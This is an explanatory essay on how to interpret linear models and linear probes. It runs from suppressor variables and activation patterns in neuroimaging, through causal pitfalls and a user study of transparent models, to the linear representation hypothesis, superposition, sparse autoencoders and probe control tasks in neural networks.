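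Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give this example with one electrode that picks up brain activity and a strong heartbeat, and another that picks up only the heartbeat. Statisticians call the second channel a suppressor variable, because it has no statistical relationship with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance. With $x_1$ alone, the best readout is $x_1/2$, which has a mean squared error of 1/2. Adding the second channel reduces the error to zero. The weight of −1 correctly describes the model but doesn't show where the signal is.

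To find out, Haufe and colleagues reverse the direction of the model. The readout is a backward model, which computes an estimate $\hat s = w^\top x$ from the data. A forward model describes the data in terms of that estimate, as $x = a\hat s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is everything in the data that is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. They prove that for each backward model there is exactly one such forward model, with

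$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, the variance of $\hat s$ is 1 and

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The corrected values, called an activation pattern, are the amounts by which each channel rises with the signal. Small changes to the two channels show how far the weights and the pattern can diverge:

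| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Weights that recover $s$ | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s + n$ | $n$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $s + n$ | $n/10$ | $(1, -10)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $s + n$ | $s/2 + n$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ |
| $s$ | $s + n$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

In the second row, the irrelevant channel has by far the largest weight. In the third row, $x_2$ rises with the signal but has a negative weight. In the last row, $x_2$ contains the signal but has a weight of zero.

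These examples are extreme because the channels have no noise of their own. If the second electrode records $n$ plus independent noise with variance 9, the weights for predicting $s$ become 0.53 and −0.05, and the false impression nearly disappears. Haufe and colleagues show that weights and patterns are proportional if the channels are uncorrelated, but add that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

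In another simulation, of 100 datasets with 64 channels, a signal and a stronger distractor overlapped in one corner of a grid. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalties on the size of the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, and the correction raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. In all versions, the uncorrected weights were large in a corner that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were also stable across the datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. A penalty that sets many weights to zero makes a model shorter, but the remaining weights are no better a guide to where the signal is.

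Nobody knows the true pattern in real recordings, but physics allows a partial check. Haufe and colleagues recorded electrical activity from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a person resting with his eyes closed. They extracted five rhythmic components and tested whether a single electrical source in the brain could have produced each one. For the patterns, the best-fitting sources gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and their locations were consistent with earlier research. For the uncorrected weights, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.56, and the best-fitting sources were all at the surface of the brain.

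For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern $\Sigma_x w$ is exactly the covariance of each input with the target, which an analyst can compute without fitting a model. The pattern therefore describes the data and can't show which inputs the model uses. In the last row of the table, $x_2$ has a pattern value of 1, although the model ignores it. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue produces a signal needs the pattern, but an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden input needs the weight.

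When a model extracts several features at once, the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Replacing the features with $M\hat s$ turns $A$ into $AM^{-1}$. The corrected patterns therefore have the ambiguity described above, and they're only as meaningful as the features the analyst chose. Even their signs can be influenced by arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values when it applies the correction to magnetic recordings of the brain.

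Methods for explaining nonlinear models often have the same weakness. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular ones reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear, so they also assign importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many such methods on linear data with a known answer, and they performed poorly. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) reports a proof that, even with two inputs and a linear model, many methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance, as in the second row of the table. In a photograph, a suppressor could be a patch of background that reveals the lighting. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction by fitting a linear model around one input at a time and then transforming its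 weights. On the image benchmark from *XAI-TRIS*, the resulting explanations marked fewer irrelevant pixels as important. Directions inside deep networks can mislead in a similar way.

### Weights, patterns and causes

It is tempting to read the pattern $(1, 0)$ as proof that the signal causes the activity in $x_1$. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that, in these data, $x_1$ covaries with the estimated signal and $x_2$ doesn't. If one also assumes that the equations $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$ describe how the recordings came about, then it's possible to work out what different interventions would do:

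| Intervention | Change in $x_1$ | Change in $x_2$ | Change in the output $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the brain signal $s$ by 1 | $+1$ | $0$ | $+1$ |
| Raise the heartbeat $n$ by 1 | $+1$ | $+1$ | $0$ |
| Edit the recorded value of $x_2$ by 1 | $0$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |

The weights predict the result of the last intervention and the pattern predicts the effect of the first on the channels, but neither can confirm the equations. If $x_1$ and $s$ are Gaussian, a linear model in which $s$ influences $x_1$ fits the data just as well as one in which $x_1$ influences $s$. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that non-Gaussianity can sometimes reveal the direction here too, under further assumptions. An experiment is more convincing, because if researchers set $s$ themselves, for example by choosing when to show a picture, a channel that changes with $s$ must be responding to the picture or to something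 that accompanied it.

The last possibility matters because correlated causes look alike. If a third channel records another brain process whose correlation with $s$ is 0.8, the channel's pattern value will be 0.8, even though the signal never reaches that channel. Haufe and colleagues say that data analysis can't determine whether such a correlation comes from the brain's organisation or from a badly designed experiment.

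Lipton recalls a medical example in which the association itself was misleading. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. Haufe's correction wouldn't have exposed the error, because asthma was associated with lower risk in the data.

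Weights can even change sign when the designer adds an input. Lipton mentions that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes indicators such as old age. Suppose vaccination halves everyone's risk, but older people are more vulnerable and get vaccinated more often:

| Group | Vaccinated | Their flu risk | Unvaccinated | Their flu risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
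| 1,000 older people | 800 | 10% | 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 younger people | 200 | 2% | 800 | 4% |

Overall, 8.4% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 7.2% of unvaccinated people, so a linear regression on vaccination alone gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points. When age is added as a second input, the weight becomes −6 points. Both regressions summarize the data correctly, but only the second shows that the vaccine lowers the risk of flu, and a reader can't tell from the first regression's weights that age is missing.

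Adding more inputs does not always solve this problem, because when inputs are correlated, very different weights can fit almost equally well, which makes individual weights unstable. *Beyond linear regression* warns about this for brain scans, where neighbouring locations usually have similar activity. In the extreme case, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical and the target equals both of them. The weights $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(10, -9)$ all predict it perfectly. Ridge regression picks roughly $(0.5, 0.5)$ only because it penalizes the squares of the weights.

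### Engineered inputs

Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform about as well as deep networks, and that they then lose decomposability because these inputs have no intuitive explanation. He cites his work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on medical records. Only with such inputs could their linear models approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which process measurements in sequence.

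To see what gets lost, take a risk score based on three heart-rate readings:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - 0.5\,\text{maximum} + 2\,\text{range}.$$

The score is linear in the mean, maximum and range, but a nurse records individual heart rates. For the readings 80, 90 and 100, raising the last one by 3 raises the mean by 1 and both the maximum and the range by 3, so the score goes up by 5.5. Raising the first one by 3 raises the mean by 1 and lowers the range by 3, so the score drops by 5. The weight of +1 on the mean can't be read as the effect of a faster heart rate, because changing the mean requires changing a reading, which usually changes the other two terms as well. With hundreds of such inputs, working out the effect of one reading is about as hard as for a nonlinear model.

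Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, so Lipton concludes that the choice is often between algorithmic transparency, which favours linear models, and decomposability, which favours deep ones. This overstates how decomposable deep networks are. Lipton's definition also covers parameters and calculations, and a network trained on raw heart rates has thousands of weights that no one can explain. Its advantage is limited to the inputs, where an analyst can ask a meaningful question such as "what if this reading had been 90?" and answer it by running the model.

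How much the argument matters depends on the task. The linear models of gene activity in the previous section needed little more than logarithms, which most biologists find easy to interpret. Modeling driving preferences, however, required a feature that Katz and colleagues could understand only by plotting it. Lipton himself accepts that linear models seem to have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason for this.

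### Do people make better decisions with a transparent model?

A model can have few inputs with obvious meanings and still not help its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. In dollars, its simpler version was

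$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

A second version kept these weights and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The models explained 82% of the variance in prices.

In the first experiment, each participant saw either the two-input or the eight-input version, with the weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour on these had to come from the presentation. After ten practice rounds, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new apartments, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

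People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions much better than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The simple, transparent model was clearly simulatable in Lipton's sense. But these people followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-input version with hidden weights. For ordinary apartments, participants who saw a model made more accurate estimates than those who didn't, but most would have done better still by copying its prediction.

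The last two apartments were meant to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom and doesn't account for the number of bedrooms, so it overvalues a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. It predicts about 1.5 million dollars for one such apartment of 726 square feet. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the weights might have helped them notice the problem. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

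The later experiments varied the procedure. The table gives results for the three-bathroom apartment, with the published test statistics converted into standard deviations:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | How much less people corrected the model when they saw its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower, closer to the US median | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate first, before seeing any model | 0.01 (not significant) |
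| 4, no warning | about 400 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | about 400 | A message that the layout is unusual | 0.00 (not significant) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that seeing the weights overloaded people with information and made them overlook the apartment's odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because a one-line warning removed the difference. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small difference remained but was no longer significant. The third experiment is also consistent with this explanation, since people who had already estimated the price had looked at the apartment before they saw the model. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because people who could see the weights guessed the model's inflated prediction more accurately and then had that number in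 front of them when they made their own estimate.

Overload would also explain a result that the researchers found only after the fact. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight inputs with their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from them on ordinary apartments and estimated the price least accurately. A person can work through eight weights by hand, so a model can be simulatable in principle and still have too many numbers for its users.

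Participants' confidence in the model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-input model than in the eight-input one with hidden weights, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment. The third measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the model's, and again found no significant difference between the two models.

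All four experiments used laypeople and the same kind of model for one task, and doctors or engineers who work with a model every day may behave differently. People using the two-input model could also see six facts about each apartment that the model didn't use, which may have made them trust it less.

Visible weights can help someone who is looking for cases where a model will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the weight on bathrooms that the model would overvalue extra ones. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants could see the same weight, but their task was to price one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for the model's failures.

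## Do deep networks already store their features linearly?

A linear map cannot compute XOR, but it may still work well for reading features from a deep network that can, if the network gives each feature its own direction. If the features' arrangement is curved or folded, the map may miss a feature or blend it with others, and inspecting the map's weights will not show the error.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks do use directions. If the features of an input have the values $z_1, z_2, \dots$, then the hidden state is

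$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A feature can be a complicated function of the input, such as whether a text is about dogs, and the network may need many nonlinear layers to compute it. Only the step from the features to the hidden state has to be linear. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as it would if gender and royalty each had a direction.

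### Strong, weak and causal versions

Hundreds of papers now use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several versions. The strong version says that networks represent all their features as directions, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak version says that they represent some features this way, which is almost impossible to refute because finding a feature represented differently doesn't contradict it.

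The causal version, which Lee and colleagues trace to Park and colleagues, is about pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It has three parts: the differences between the members of each pair lie in one subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output. Park and colleagues connected the three parts mathematically, but only for the last layer, just before the model produces the next word. In experiments, linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

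They propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim should name the model, the layer, the feature $f$ and the data $D$. The feature is then linearly represented if some weights $W$ and constants $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\text{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\ f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state at that layer and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the analyst is willing to tolerate. This only covers what an analyst can read from the hidden state. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, and testing it takes an intervention.

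Whether a model appears to store relations linearly can depend on which relations are tested. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, found that two language models represented the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. Linear relations tended to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data.

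### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a language-model-style network that learned to produce legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone. Its hidden states nevertheless contained the board position. Small nonlinear networks could recover the position accurately, but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to store the board nonlinearly.

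*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reversed this conclusion by labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it only needs to represent which discs belong to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62–75% accurate for black and white, and 99% accurate in a middle layer for "mine" and "yours".

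The difference is another case of XOR. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal:

| Player to move | Disc | $m$ | $t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | white |
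| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ separates black from white here, so a linear probe for colour would fail even if the network stored both $m$ and $t$ perfectly as directions. An accuracy of 62–75% may not reflect any information about colour. Halfway through a game, 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty, so a probe that recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of the others would be right on about 73% of the board.

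Adding vectors along the "mine" and "yours" directions to the hidden state also changed the predicted moves as expected, which is evidence that the network uses these directions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for these features works even in a single-layer network.

This is good evidence for linear features in one small network, but it also shows that the hypothesis is hard to test, because whenever a linear probe fails, somebody can look for a different feature that a linear probe would find. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and that nonlinear codes can be redescribed as linear codes for "more exotic features". An analyst who wants to know about colour cannot use a better feature until somebody thinks of it.

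### Reasons to expect directions

Each unit in a network first takes a weighted sum of the previous hidden state. Elhage and colleagues argue that this favours storing features as directions, because a unit can then pick out a feature in a single step. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cites a similar earlier argument, that one matrix multiplication can give every unit its own selection of linear features. A network that used directions could also generalise better from limited data, since anything it learned about a feature's direction would apply wherever that feature occurred.

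Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make a stronger claim about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer computes the score of each possible next word as a weighted sum of its last hidden state, and parts of its attention mechanism are linear too. Suppose such a readout $w$ recovers a feature in every context. If two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$ have the same value of the feature, then $w \cdot h(c_1) = w \cdot h(c_2)$, so

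$$w \cdot \big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0.$$

The two hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The information the readout uses therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. Saurez and colleagues call this the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

The theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature and doesn't show that this is true of any given feature, so it explains less than its name suggests. The same algebra holds for any linear readout of any hidden state, even in an untrained network. Saurez and colleagues also say that the theorem may not cover features that act through nonlinear steps, such as the part of attention that determines which words to draw on.

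In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic, and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. A linear output layer would have forced the final hidden state to be linearly readable, but without one the outcome depended on the run. The middle layers of a language model are less constrained than its last layer, because the nonlinear units that follow them can read a nonlinear code such as XOR.

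Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a word's hidden state can serve as the direction for the concept it names. For example, they used the hidden state for "France" to recognise phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best part of the attention mechanism in Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, classified 83% of the phrases correctly for five countries, without any training. Accuracy was 52% for six emotions, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

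### More features than dimensions

Only $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional hidden state can all be perpendicular to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see how they would cope. In the simplest case, the network has to compress two features into one number and then recover them. One solution gives the features opposite directions, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and recovers them with ReLUs as $\max(h, 0)$ and $\max(-h, 0)$:

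| Features $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden state $h$ | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.8,\ 0)$ | $0.8$ | $(0.8,\ 0)$ |
| $(0,\ 0.5)$ | $-0.5$ | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |
| $(0.8,\ 0.5)$ | $0.3$ | $(0.3,\ 0)$ |

This works unless both features are active at once, which happens for only one input in 400 if each is independently active 5% of the time. Without the ReLUs, the first row would give $(0.8, -0.8)$, so the second feature would seem strongly negative when it is absent. Linear versions of these networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. They kept the most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA does.

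In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

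Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each neighbour, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Adding a negative constant before a ReLU can remove small false readings, but it also weakens the true ones. Interference can be much smaller in high dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how far their results carry over to real networks.

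### How many features can a linear map read?

Superposition causes a problem for linear probes even if the hypothesis is true. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that linear probes can recover the features from it. If $b_i$ is the probe for feature $i$, its reading is

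$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The first term should equal $z_i$, and the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose there are $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are active at once. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions the hidden state needs so that every reading is within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Leaving out constants that depend on $\varepsilon$, the answers are:

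| How the analyst reads the features | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | $k \log(m/k)$ | |
| Linear probes only | $k^2 \log m$ | $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k} \log(m/k)$ |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals with few active parts from a small number of measurements. The second row is new, and it means that doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need but only about doubles the dimensions that a nonlinear method needs. The total number of features matters much less, since squaring $m$ only doubles $\log m$. A hidden state can therefore store exponentially many linearly readable features, as long as few are active at once.

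For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues choose the directions at random and use each one as its own probe. Two random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In an unlucky case, the interference from $k$ active features adds up to about $k/\sqrt{d}$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. The factor $\log m$ accounts for the pairs with the largest overlap among all $m$ features.

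The lower bound shows that no choice of directions can do much better. With too few dimensions, some probe overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together produces an error above $\varepsilon$. Adding a constant and a ReLU after each probe barely changes the bound, because a ReLU can't separate inputs that a threshold on the same weighted sum can't separate.

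These bounds have to hold for every combination of active features, and most combinations cause less interference than the worst case. With ten active features and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and typical interference is about $\sqrt{10/4096} \approx 0.05$. A probe can therefore be accurate on nearly all test data and still fail on an unusual combination.

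Garg and colleagues also prove that a feature's direction can be almost perpendicular to the probe that reads it. The direction and the probe correspond to Haufe's pattern and weights, which were $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ for the signal in the two-sensor example. But if all directions and probes have length 1 and the error is tiny, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

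### Onions, circles and spirals

The clearest counterexample to the strong version comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks used a different scale for each position in the sequence, which produced concentric layers.

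For a simplified version, give symbol A the direction $(1, 0)$ and symbol B the direction $(0, 1)$, and scale the three positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes $(1.01, 0.1)$. To check whether the third symbol is A, one has to look at the last digit of the first number. The possible values are:

- with A in third place: 0.01, 0.11, 1.01, 1.11;
- with B in third place: 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1.

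The values in the two lists alternate when sorted together, so no single threshold separates them. The second coordinate doesn't help because it is always 1.11 minus the first. A linear probe therefore fails even though the hidden state determines the whole sequence. But only the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, relied on this code alone. Networks with 128 or more units stored the symbols in a separate linear subspace for each position, although the onion code was also compatible with that arrangement.

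Language models provide milder counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday. Lee and colleagues also list studies that found spirals in how three models represent numbers when adding two-digit numbers, and in how a larger Llama model represents the periodic table.

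A single linear feature loses half the variance of a circle, as in the compression example earlier, but two linear features keep all of it because the circle lies in a plane. A linear classifier can also pick out any one day, since the seven points are the corners of a convex polygon and a straight line can separate any corner from the others. A simple spiral needs three features, such as $(n,\ \cos(2\pi n/10),\ \sin(2\pi n/10))$, where the first coordinate gives the size of a whole number $n$ and the other two give its last digit. Circles and spirals are therefore counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with every feature having its own small subspace.

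The computation on a circle may still be nonlinear. Moving forward by a fixed number of days is a rotation, which is linear. If the number of days also varies, the model has to add two angles, and

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

contains products of the coordinates. An analyst who has found the plane can see where each day is but doesn't yet know how the model does the addition.

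Allowing subspaces also weakens the hypothesis. Every code lies in a subspace if the subspace can be the whole hidden state, so the hypothesis is informative only when the subspace is small. Finding a feature in two dimensions out of several thousand is a substantial result. The feature's shape within those dimensions can also be disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), as its title indicates, challenges the circular picture of weekdays and examines sentences in which the day is uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

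*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a strong version of the hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that a direction approximates some features well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no pretrained model was known to represent a causal variable (a quantity the model's computation depends on) nonlinearly. They counted the circular representations of weekdays as linear features with more than one dimension. Defenders of linear methods could therefore still argue in 2025 that nobody had found a truly nonlinear code in a large language model.

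*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) finds that representations of instructions in language models combine nonlinearly in their effect on the output. This doesn't contradict Geiger and colleagues, because two features can each have a direction and still interact nonlinearly, as $m$ and $t$ do in Othello. Kim (2026) directly challenges the 2025 claim in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, which reports a nonlinearly encoded feature with a causal effect on the behaviour of two pretrained chat models. A single preprint isn't enough to overturn the claim, and a flexible nonlinear map can change a network's output without revealing a variable that the network normally uses.

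### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe needs labelled examples of a known feature. To look for unknown ones, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from the hidden states alone. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions and the dictionary contains three directions, 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

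One common version handles the hidden state $h = (-1, \sqrt3)$ as follows:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each dictionary direction. If it uses the directions themselves as weights, the scores are −1, 2 and −1.
2. It keeps the highest scores and sets the others to zero. Keeping one gives the code $(0, 2, 0)$.
3. The decoder adds up the chosen directions, weighted by their scores. Here $2d_2 = (-1, \sqrt3)$, which is exactly $h$.
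4. During training, an algorithm adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error over many hidden states.

In symbols, with constants added, steps 1 to 3 are

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The second step, selection, is the only nonlinear one. Without it, the three scores would always add up to zero, so the third could be computed from the other two. Selection allows different features to be active for different inputs, so the autoencoder can have more features in total than there are dimensions. Among hidden states that activate the same features, the whole map is still linear.

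Selection can also give wrong results when features overlap. If the hidden state is $d_1 + d_2$, the scores are ½, ½ and −1. Keeping the two highest scores identifies the right features but gives them half their true strength. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so overlaps can be smaller, but the dictionaries are also much larger.

Some of the directions that researchers have found are very specific. Lee and colleagues describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and say that increasing its activity steered the model's text towards the bridge. One example doesn't show how well an autoencoder performs in general, so it helps to compare autoencoders with plain linear methods on tasks with known answers. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 and, according to Saurez and colleagues, found that autoencoder features did not consistently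 beat simple linear baselines.

Saurez and colleagues found similar results in 2026, though they weren't trying to rank the methods. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear map trained only on the names of the classes, such as "France", across eight classification tasks and four language models. The linear map was more accurate in 26 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3 8B, it scored 54% on emotions against the autoencoder's 38%, but 88% on languages against the autoencoder's 94%. The autoencoders had learned only from short phrases written for these tasks, so larger autoencoders might do better. An analyst also has least need of a dictionary when the classes are already known.

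It is also useful to compare a trained network with one whose weights are random. A linear readout can recover a lot from random features, so *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) warns that a probe may succeed on a model that lacks the structure it seems to reveal. If an autoencoder found equally meaningful directions in an untrained copy of a language model, those directions might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned.

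A dictionary of single directions can also obscure a feature that needs several. An autoencoder could reconstruct the weekday circle with seven directions, one for each day. An analyst who looked at them one at a time would see seven unrelated features, because the circular order only appears when the directions are viewed together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used sparse autoencoders to find its circles, but it also needed a test for features that don't split into separate one-dimensional parts.

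## What does a successful linear probe prove?

Much of the evidence for linear features comes from linear probes, such as the one that was 99% accurate for "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network. To train a probe, an analyst runs labelled inputs through a network, records the hidden states and fits a small model that predicts the labels from them. The network itself stays frozen. The labels could be parts of speech, for example. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it", so a probe that sees only the hidden state $h$ at that word needs some trace of the context. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of $h$ for each label $t$ and converts these scores into probabilities:

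$$p(t \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh).$$

Training adjusts only $W$. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

If the probe were a large network, high accuracy would be weak evidence about $h$, because the probe itself might have learned the task. For example, a large network can learn to tag parts of speech from the raw sentence, without $h$. A linear probe can compute much less on its own. It also resembles the probed network's last layer, which is usually a linear classifier.

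### Can a probe memorise the answers?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

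| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, but it is far better at memorising. Shrinking the nonlinear probe to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe can also memorise, since it gets 71% of the random tags right.

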